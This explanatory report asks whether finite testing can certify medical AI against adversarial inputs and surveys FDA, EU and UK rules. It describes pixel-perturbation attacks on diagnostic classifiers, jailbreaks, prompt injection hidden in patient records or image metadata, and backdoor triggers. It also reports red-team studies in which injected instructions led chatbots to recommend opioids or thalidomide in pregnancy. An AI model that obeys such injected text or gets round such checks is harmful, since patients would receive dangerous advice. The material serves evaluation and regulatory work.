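# Can a limited number of tests certify a medical AI system against adversarial inputs?

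## What would it mean to certify a medical AI system against adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make an AI system give a wrong or harmful output. For example, spammers misspell words to get past email filters. Much of the present research grew out of a finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that a program that labels a photograph correctly can change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice (recounted in Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). Medical imaging relies on the same kind of program, called a neural network. Patients also consult large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate text and have their own weaknesses.

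A manufacturer seeking approval for a medical AI system must show a regulator that the system is safe for its intended use, meaning a stated medical purpose, group of users and setting. Part of the evidence comes from tests, which are limited by the test budget, the number of trials the tester can run and score. There are far more possible inputs than trials. The number of possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 120,000 digits. A certificate is a stated guarantee about the system's behaviour, including its assumptions and, if it rests on sampling, its confidence level. Whether a limited test budget can support a certificate depends on what the certificate claims.

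### Two example systems

An image classifier takes a scan or photograph and returns a label, usually with a degree of confidence. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin. They started each one from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on public medical images. The models are now old, but the experiment is still a clear example of the problem.

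The other system is a triage chatbot, a language model that advises patients on how urgently to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test set for such chatbots, sorts the advice into four actions: ask for more information, look after yourself and watch the symptoms, see a clinician without urgency, or get urgent care. The right action depends on what the patient has disclosed so far. If a patient writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the chatbot should ask questions. If the patient then reports weakness on one side of the body, the chatbot should send them to emergency care at once. If they instead mention a skipped meal and a quick recovery, brief self-care advice may be enough. Advice that is too relaxed delays treatment, and advice that is too urgent fills emergency departments. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots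 for health information within the past year.

### Adversarial inputs and the people who supply them

Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if an image classifier confirms that the mole looks malignant. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each operation has a photograph of a harmless mole and wants the classifier to call it melanoma. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the classifier towards the wrong answer. It changes all the pixels by a small step in those directions, brings any pixel that has changed by more than a set limit back within it, and repeats. When Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 rounds of this attack against their skin classifier, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to zero, and the altered photographs looked unchanged.

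The dermatologist could instead submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones. An altered version of the patient's own image would pass that check. They also name others with a motive to alter images, such as a company that wants the tumours in its drug trial to appear to shrink, or an insurer that wants mild eye disease to go undetected so that it need not pay for surgery. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they cite a real case with a similar motive, in which a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures.

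Adversarial inputs to the triage chatbot involve changes to wording, whereas those to the classifier involve changes to pixels. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a message from a patient who takes medication for ischaemic heart disease, reports chest tightness, and asks whether it is "really anxiety". The model followed the patient's framing, discussing anxiety at length and suggesting emergency care only if further symptoms appeared. Clinicians judged this a serious mistake. That patient was not attacking the model, but one who wants to hear that no hospital visit is necessary could choose the same framing on purpose, and another who wants a same-day appointment could exaggerate. Users can also present a request as fiction or role-play to get round a model's safeguards. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* lists this practice, known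 as jailbreaking, among the threats to health systems.

The attacker may also be someone the patient never meets. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model through outside material such as a retrieved document. For example, a third party could plant a sentence in a patient's record telling any model that reads it to advise rest at home. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes places to hide such instructions, including metadata, invisible characters and the medical image itself. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing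 Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) inserted instructions into simulated consultations and obtained unsafe recommendations in the great majority of them.

### Noise, new hospitals and poisoned training data

A test that adds random noise to images can easily miss every adversarial input, because noise usually does far less harm than an adversarial change of the same size. A simplified classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are equal in size but either positive or negative. If an attacker shifts each of 50,176 pixels by a small amount in the direction that raises the total, the combined effect is 50,176 times that of a single shift. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the combined effect is typically about 224 times that of a single shift, 224 being the square root of 50,176. The attacker's change therefore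 moves the score about 224 times as far as the noise does. Real networks are more complicated, but Finlayson and colleagues likewise report that adversarial inputs occupy a comparatively small part of the space of inputs and that adding random noise does not undo them.

Medical systems also fail when circumstances change and nobody intends harm. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists a pneumonia detector that performed poorly on X-rays from hospitals other than the one it came from, and a melanoma system that responded to the ink marks surgeons draw on skin. A new scanner or patient population changes which inputs are common, and a tester can collect a sample from the new hospital and measure again. An attacker, however, looks for any input the system handles badly, even a rare one. An ink mark that a surgeon drew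 to plan an operation is an ordinary feature of the data, but the same mark is an adversarial input if someone drew it to sway the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues make the general point that what matters about such an input is that an adversary supplied it.

Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, is a different threat. Vassilev and colleagues place it in the training stage, where the attacker alters the examples the system learns from, whereas the attacks above target a finished system through its inputs. A backdoor combines the two: the attacker plants a hidden response during training and later triggers it with a chosen pattern in the input.

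### Threat models and the size of a change

A claim of resistance needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The fraudulent dermatologist, for example, might want a harmless mole to be labelled "malignant". He might be able to submit images and see the answers but not inspect the network, and he might be free to edit the file before submission as long as it still shows his patient's mole. Each part of the threat model affects the result. For instance, an attacker with full knowledge of the system (a white-box attacker) can compute the best way to change every pixel, while one with little or no such knowledge (a black-box attacker) must query the system or practise on a substitute.

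*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends this requirement on scientific grounds. Without a threat model, either no experiment can refute a claim of robustness or any experiment can, because an attacker with unlimited powers always wins. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) says manufacturers should include the threat model when they define a medical device's scope. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, since the rates measure different risks.

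Most of the mathematics concerns one narrow kind of attacker, who receives an ordinary input and may change it only by a bounded amount. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r means that the distance between them is at most r. Under one common measure of distance, this means that no pixel changes by more than r. An unrestricted adversarial input can take any form and be any distance from ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe several cases between these extremes, such as an attacker who may change an image freely as long as its content is preserved. The dermatologist arguably fits this case. The insurer never sees the original photograph, so his alterations can be noticeable beside it as long as they don't look suspicious on their own.

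The idea of a bounded change fits text less well. One can count altered words, but adding the single word "not" to a message about chest pain may change what the chatbot should advise.

### Three claims that a certificate might make

Let fail(x) equal 1 if the system's output on input x counts as a failure under a stated scoring rule, and 0 if it does not. The failure-rate claim concerns a test distribution D, the probability distribution from which the tester draws inputs, for example the messages that one clinic's patients send in a year. It puts a ceiling p on the failure rate, the probability that an input from D produces a failure:

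Pr[fail(x) = 1] ≤ p, for x drawn from D.

A finite test can support such a ceiling only at some level of confidence, even if no failure turns up.

The stated-attack claim lets an attacker act on x after the tester has drawn it. It may cover every change up to size r, or only the output of a particular attack procedure A:

Pr[some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r has fail(x′) = 1] ≤ q, or
Pr[fail(A(x)) = 1] ≤ q.

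The every-input claim involves no probability at all:

fail(x) = 0 for every possible x.

The every-input claim implies the others for any p and q. The version that covers all changes up to size r also implies a failure-rate claim with p = q, because leaving x alone is a change of size zero. The reverse inferences fail. Suppose a triage chatbot has a failure rate of at most p on D, and someone alters it to advise rest at home whenever a message contains a certain twelve-character string that has probability zero under D. Its failure rate on D does not change, but anyone who knows the string can cause a failure every time by attaching it to a description of a heart attack. The every-input claim is then false although the failure-rate claim is still true, and this would be so even if p were zero and the tester knew it for certain.

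Such a weakness can arise from ordinary training, without anyone planting it. The skin classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked was trained this way, and it correctly classified 87.6% of unaltered test images but none of the altered ones.

The stated-attack claim becomes a failure-rate claim in one case, when the attack procedure takes no account of the particular system under attack. Gilmer and colleagues observe that such a procedure produces inputs with a fixed distribution. A tester can then sample from that distribution and estimate the system's failure rate on it. If the attacker studies the system and adapts, the distribution is no longer fixed.

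Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) points out that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against a slight rotation of the image. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual proof about bounded changes shows only that the system gives the same answer to x and to every x′ within distance r, not that the answer is right. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would earn a perfect certificate of this kind. To conclude that no failure occurs, one must also know that the answer is correct for x and for every x′ within r.

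### Who decides what the right answer is?

That last condition explains much of the appeal of small changes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) raises the question of how to score a system on inputs that nobody has labelled. If a change is too small to affect what an image shows, the altered image can keep the original's label, and a computer can score millions of attacks without human help. An unrestricted input has no original to take a label from, so a person or a machine has to judge whether the output is a failure.

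Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image to programs that tell birds from bicycles. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed on what the image showed and the program confidently gave the other answer. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) give a more formal definition, in which the correct label is the one human annotators choose most often. They assume the original image has exactly one correct label, because otherwise an attacker could claim success by moving the system from one valid answer to another.

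Ambiguous cases are harder to set aside in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks, and that a classifier is likely to be most useful on borderline images, where tampering is also hardest to spot. When a photograph of a suspicious mole is ambiguous, a biopsy can settle whether the mole is malignant. But if an attacker composes an image that belongs to no patient, there is nobody to examine, and the label "malignant" is neither true nor false.

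It is also hard to define what counts as a failure for the chatbot. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) notes that patients' messages often omit how long a symptom has lasted or how severe it is. Clinicians who read the same message may rate its urgency differently, and *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) notes that a mismatch with the expected rating may reflect an ambiguous case as much as a chatbot's error. If a patient conceals chest pain and the chatbot advises rest, the advice is right given the message but dangerous given the patient's condition. The scoring rule must specify which of these standards applies before anyone can count failures. If it is the patient's condition, no chatbot that ever tells a patient to stay at home can satisfy the every-input claim, because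 any message may omit the symptom that matters.

A test may let a system decline to answer when it is unsure, as the bird-and-bicycle contest did. The organisers let a program abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary images, because a program that always declined would never make a mistake. When a triage chatbot declines, the patient still has to decide whether to go to hospital, so the scoring rule would need to define when declining counts as a failure.

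## What do medical device regulators require?

Neither US nor EU law specifies how many tests medical AI systems in general must pass or what failure rate is acceptable. In both jurisdictions, the manufacturer proposes what to measure and what result would be good enough, and a reviewer decides whether the evidence supports the intended use. Regulators treat adversarial inputs mainly as a cybersecurity issue. The EU's AI Act names them in an article that does not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, they appear in guidance and discussion documents, which do not bind manufacturers.

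### The US standard of reasonable assurance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software with a medical purpose can count as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest kind, need premarket approval, and the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence to get it.

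The FDA requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". It considers a device safe if valid scientific evidence shows that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population. It does not have to be right on every possible input, so a classifier that misses some melanomas can meet both conditions if it does enough good overall. The standard is therefore closest to a claim about the failure rate among the intended patients, although the regulations do not require the manufacturer to state a maximum rate.

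The intended use also determines whether FDA regulates the software. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility and certain tools that give clinicians recommendations they can check for themselves. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, gives obtaining insurance pre-authorisation as an example of an administrative function. The mole classifier from the previous section would be a device if a company sold it as an aid to diagnosis. If the company sold it purely to check insurance claims, it might not be a device, and FDA would then not review whether the fraudulent dermatologist could fool it.

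The exclusion for clinicians' tools does not cover a triage chatbot that advises patients directly. But FDA has not yet made clear which generative AI functions it will regulate as devices, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington.

### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Most AI devices fall in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through 510(k) premarket notification. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing to one already legally on sale. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI devices have been authorised, 96% of them through this route. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024.

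Kim, who researches law and computer science at Ohio State University, describes 510(k) as a pathway designed to remove the need for safety and efficacy testing. This is a stronger claim than the Congressional Research Service's description, which includes performance testing in the comparison. Either way, equivalence to an older device is weak evidence that a new one resists attacks. Suppose that an old skin classifier and a new one each label about 88% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The reviewer then has some reason to expect similar results in the clinic. But if nobody has attacked either classifier, the new one might fail on every altered photograph, as the classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked did. If the manufacturer did run the same attack on both, the new device would only have to match the old one, which might itself fail on every altered photograph.

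### Cybersecurity duties

In 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers any "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The manufacturer must maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", and must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. Both example systems would probably count, since hospitals usually run image classifiers on a network and patients use chatbots online.

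These duties cover how a company designs and maintains its product, and section 524B does not set a test for the trained model. It is also unclear how well the word "cybersecure" applies to adversarial inputs. The dermatologist who uploads a doctored photograph logs in with his own password and does not break into the system, and the software returns the wrong label while running as its makers built it.

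FDA partly addressed adversarial inputs in a January 2025 draft guidance, "Artificial Intelligence Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations" (title as given in Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*). Its cybersecurity discussion lists model evasion, its name for attacks through adversarial inputs, alongside data poisoning. The draft sets no pass mark for resistance to either. FDA marked it as not for implementation and took comments until 7 April 2025. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions later final guidance on planned changes to AI devices (August 2025) and on cybersecurity (February 2026), but no final version of this draft. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

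Unlike the rest of device regulation, a 2023 edition of FDA's general cybersecurity guidance tells manufacturers to rate a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past data cannot supply the probability of a deliberate attack. It also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. The manufacturer should report the testers' independence and expertise, along with the scope, duration, methods and results of the testing. The guidance sets no minimum duration. Such a report can support a claim about the attacks that the testers tried, but it gives no failure rate, because the testers did not draw those attacks from a stated distribution.

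### FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, FDA discussed chatbots and similar systems at greater length in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA states that this discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It does not change policy or specify what evidence manufacturers should submit, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to act on its ideas.

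As of June 2026, FDA had little experience authorising devices based on generative AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote that month that FDA did not appear to have authorised any, though it had given a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares manufacturers' submissions, cites a possible counterexample, a product from the company UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may define generative AI devices differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as having a conversational interface but following a fixed protocol internally, whereas FDA's 2024 background paper counts only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality.

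FDA doubts that test methods for software with fixed outputs and inputs of a restricted form, such as a scan or a set of numbers, will work for generative AI devices. A generative system accepts whatever the user types and may give different answers to similar messages. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA considers it impractical to test every conceivable input.

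Nobody can test every possible scan or every possible chatbot prompt, but scans are easier to sample. A tester can collect X-rays from the hospitals where a classifier will work and treat them as draws from its test distribution. Predicting what people will type into a chatbot is much harder. According to FDA's 2024 paper, a user may have a combination of symptoms, laboratory results and history that never came up during development.

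FDA has proposed what it calls a competency-based approach for devices, which borrows from the way medicine licenses doctors. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every case, so they sample the doctor's knowledge and judgement, and others supervise the doctor's early practice. For devices, testers would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, rather than the underlying language model alone. The comparison is weakest for adversarial inputs, because shifting every pixel in an image of a mole by an invisible amount is unlikely to make a qualified doctor misread it.

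#### Two scales of risk

Under FDA's proposal, the amount of evidence would depend on where a device falls on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The independence scale starts with software that gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without steering the user. Next comes software that directs the user to do something, then software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally software that acts on its own.

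Innolitics reproduces some of FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low in risk. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that independently orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

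A triage chatbot directs people to act, and its mistakes can be severe. Adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice would not lower its risk level. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, FDA counts both too little and too much urgency as errors, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of excessive urgency as unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxious patients and a gradual loss of trust.

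Neither scale measures how likely an attack is or what an attacker could gain. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two scales with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, software that acts more independently gets less oversight, and its wrong outputs are more likely to lead to harm. But how often the software gives a wrong output depends on who supplies the inputs. Two triage chatbots with the same function would have the same position on the scales even if one served anonymous members of the public and the other served patients supervised by a nurse, unless FDA treated the nurse as part of the function.

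#### Benchmarking

The evaluation would have two stages. In the first, device benchmarking, testers would run many trials outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks might cover, from drug dosing to performance across dialects. One of these, scope maintenance, comes closest to an adversarial test. Testers would probe the device with adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift from the intended use. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail.

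Another area covers how quickly the device recognises an emergency as the patient tells their story, and whether it avoids giving too much reassurance. The patient who asked whether chest tightness was "really anxiety" would be a good test case. A separate area covers robustness, which testers check by repeating the same question, paraphrasing it and rearranging the facts. Ordinary paraphrases can easily miss the phrasing that an attacker would find, just as random noise in an image can miss the changes that would fool a classifier.

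FDA has not specified how many adversarial prompts to test or what share may succeed. It does suggest that manufacturers set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and that the experts who judge the outputs be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. The same expectation would apply to a language model used as a judge. FDA also warns that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, in which case a good score reflects memory. Publishing adversarial prompts creates another problem, because a developer can train a model to refuse them without making it any safer against new ones.

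#### Clinical confirmation

FDA's second stage, clinical confirmation, is meant to check that the device works as intended in more realistic conditions. A manufacturer might run the device on real patients' records, or use shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care but its outputs stay hidden. The manufacturer might also hire actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to assess how the device handles real cases, or run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study.

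Most of these methods measure performance with people who are not attacking the device. In shadow deployment, for example, the chatbot's advice never reaches the clinic, so a patient who wants a same-day appointment gains nothing by exaggerating symptoms. An actor could play a manipulative patient, but only if the study's designers thought to include that role.

For questions with no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This would imply that a failure rate is acceptable if it is no higher than a typical clinician's on the same cases. That standard would be much harder to meet on altered images than on ordinary ones, because pixel changes that clinicians can't see don't affect their answers.

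FDA also asks for advice on sample sizes. It concedes that these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", so the usual method of choosing a sample size, based on the effect a study needs to detect, may not apply. Innolitics recommends measuring an error rate with a language model as the judge, having people check a subsample, and setting the sample size as for an ordinary study of diagnostic accuracy. Lenz says that acceptance criteria should follow from the requirements a manufacturer writes when it begins the design, and that FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Covington notes that FDA has not said how much scrutiny each combination of independence and severity would receive.

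### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it closely once it is in use. The manufacturer might repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA had already noted in 2025 that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

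Specialists disagree about this exchange. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy also expects the change to save manufacturers money before they have any revenue, which is a reason to read its argument with some care. Kim, writing about FDA's broader move in this direction, objects that it weakens an already weak review process and that FDA has a poor record of surveillance and timely intervention. Lenz says FDA offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

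Monitoring is much better at catching common faults than rare attacks. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations and someone uses a successful attack ten times, the chance that the reviewers see any of those conversations is about 10%. The chance rises to about 63% after a hundred uses, but by then the system has given a hundred harmful answers. Reviewers may also fail to recognise an attack they see. If a patient hid chest pain to get the answer they wanted, the transcript shows what looks like a sensible reply to a minor complaint.

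Monitoring can cover changes made to a system after approval, which no test before approval can do. Many chatbots run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it without the device manufacturer's involvement. The earlier test results then describe a system that patients no longer use. A Predetermined Change Control Plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, lets a manufacturer describe in advance certain changes and how it will assess them, then make those changes without a new submission. FDA is considering whether manufacturers could use such plans to repeat the original benchmarks on a modified device. It also asks how a manufacturer would find out that the underlying model had changed, and whether the model's developer could file confidential information about it with FDA for device manufacturers to cite.

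The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The comments came from patients, care providers and device companies, as Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In early November, FDA was still planning its policy. Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions, and accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The first chatbots to gain clearance could likewise set the practical standard for adversarial testing.

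### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about attacks. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against data poisoning and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. These measures may prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control such attacks, so Article 15 does not require a system that never errs. It is debatable whether the fraudulent dermatologist is an unauthorised third party, since the insurer invites him to submit photographs, but his altered image is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake.

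Article 9 of the Act also requires manufacturers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A maximum failure rate would be one such threshold, but the Act sets neither that maximum nor a confidence level. It also does not specify whether the threshold should apply to ordinary inputs or to inputs produced by an attack.

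A medical AI system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. An independent organisation called a notified body carries it out and would check the AI Act's Article 15 requirements in the same procedure. The manufacturer may combine the documents for both laws.

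The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, verification and validation, and to set minimum requirements for IT security. It does not mention adversarial inputs, but a notified body could reasonably take the state of the art to include adversarial testing of an image classifier, since researchers have known about these attacks for more than a decade. The regulation does not specify which attacks to run or how many images to use.

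Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force. The European Commission had separately proposed, in December 2025, to remove medical devices from the group of products to which Article 15 applies directly.

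### The United Kingdom and technical standards

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical AI under 2002 device regulations, which set no sample size or failure rate for adversarial tests. It published guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada on change control plans in 2023 and on transparency in 2024. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme for working with manufacturers on the problems of regulating AI devices.

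Regulators in all these places rely on technical standards for detail that the law leaves out. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one written to support a particular law and officially recognised by the European Commission. ISO 14971 describes how to identify and control the risks of a device, but each manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable.

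The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. The second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a network behaves across a whole range of inputs. A manufacturer could use these methods to check that a skin classifier keeps the same label under every change to an image up to a stated size. Formal methods suit images better than chatbot conversations. The standard describes how to carry out the assessment, but the user has to choose the size, so a manufacturer could follow it correctly and obtain a proof that covers only changes far smaller than an attacker would make.

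## How often do medical AI systems fail under adversarial testing?

Researchers who attack medical AI systems usually succeed. In two studies of language models, about 94% of attacks worked, and in a third study a small change to chest X-rays cut a classifier's accuracy from 89% to 62%. Since no regulator prescribes a test, the researchers chose their own attacks, inputs and scoring rules, and the results depend heavily on those choices. A high success rate shows that a system cannot resist that attack, and even one success disproves a claim that it handles every input correctly. But most of the language-model tests used exam questions or invented cases, so they don't reliably show how often the systems would fail with a clinic's real patients.

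### Altered exam questions

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other developers. Nature Health published the study in July 2026, and a preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), describes the methods at length. The study's method, DAS ("dynamic, automatic and systematic"), uses language models to carry out red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail.

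The main test started from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Sixteen models took this test, one more than in the rest of the study. Their median score on the unaltered questions was 86%, or 80% when the instructions said that more than one option could be correct. For each model, the researchers then picked 100 questions that it had answered correctly and used another language model, OpenAI's o3, to alter each question until the tested model got it wrong. The attacking model could reverse a question, add plausible wrong options, remove the correct option, insert irrelevant details, hint that colleagues favoured a wrong answer, or change a measurement to a physically impossible value. If one alteration failed, it tried another or a combination, for up to five rounds.

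The attacks turned a median of 94% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. Faulty questions explain few of these failures. Two physicians checked samples of 100 altered questions and judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, 97% of those with impossible measurements, and 86% of those with extra options.

The number of attempts also matters. If each round succeeded 43% of the time, independently of the others, five rounds would succeed on 94% of questions. Some alterations made the questions harder. Reversing a question was the most effective single method, with an average success rate of 60%. A model that previously had to pick one right treatment now had to pick every wrong one, and missing any of them counted as a failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a model that understood the medicine would manage this, and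 that failure suggests memorised exam answers. They may be right, but doctors might also do worse on reversed questions, and without their scores it is hard to say how much of the 94% reflects memorisation.

A second test was closer to what a triage chatbot does. It used 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of health queries with criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer refers the patient to an emergency department. For each of the six best models, the attacking model picked a criterion that the first answer had met, then altered the user's message once to try to make the new answer fail it. This worked in 76% of cases on average. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judged whether each output counted as a failure.

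The HealthBench result is the more worrying of the two for a chatbot, because the models gave free-form advice and some answers broke a criterion after a single alteration. However, language models often give different answers to the same message, so some of these answers might have broken a criterion without any alteration. A control group of unaltered messages can show how often that happens.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

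In a December 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Lee and colleagues compared medical conversations with and without prompt injection. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and then asks whether it is safe. They ran each scenario as a six-turn conversation on three lightweight models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injected instruction and three times without as a control, for 108 conversations of each kind. The injected text pushed the model towards an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a tension headache, and in some scenarios cited invented research.

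The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed in every attacked conversation. Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36, but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

The advice was still unsafe two turns later in 75 of the attacked conversations. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations still contained the bad recommendation at that point, but 10 of 36 control conversations also contained a mild form of it. The attack's lasting effect on opioid advice was therefore much smaller than it would appear without the controls.

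In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on three of the strongest models then on sale, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They used only the thalidomide scenario, with five attacked and five ordinary conversations per model. The attack succeeded in all five conversations with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the ordinary conversations produced an unsafe recommendation. Five successes in five trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%, which would still be alarming for thalidomide in pregnancy. Because the test covers only one scenario, it can't show how often the same models would fail on other medical questions.

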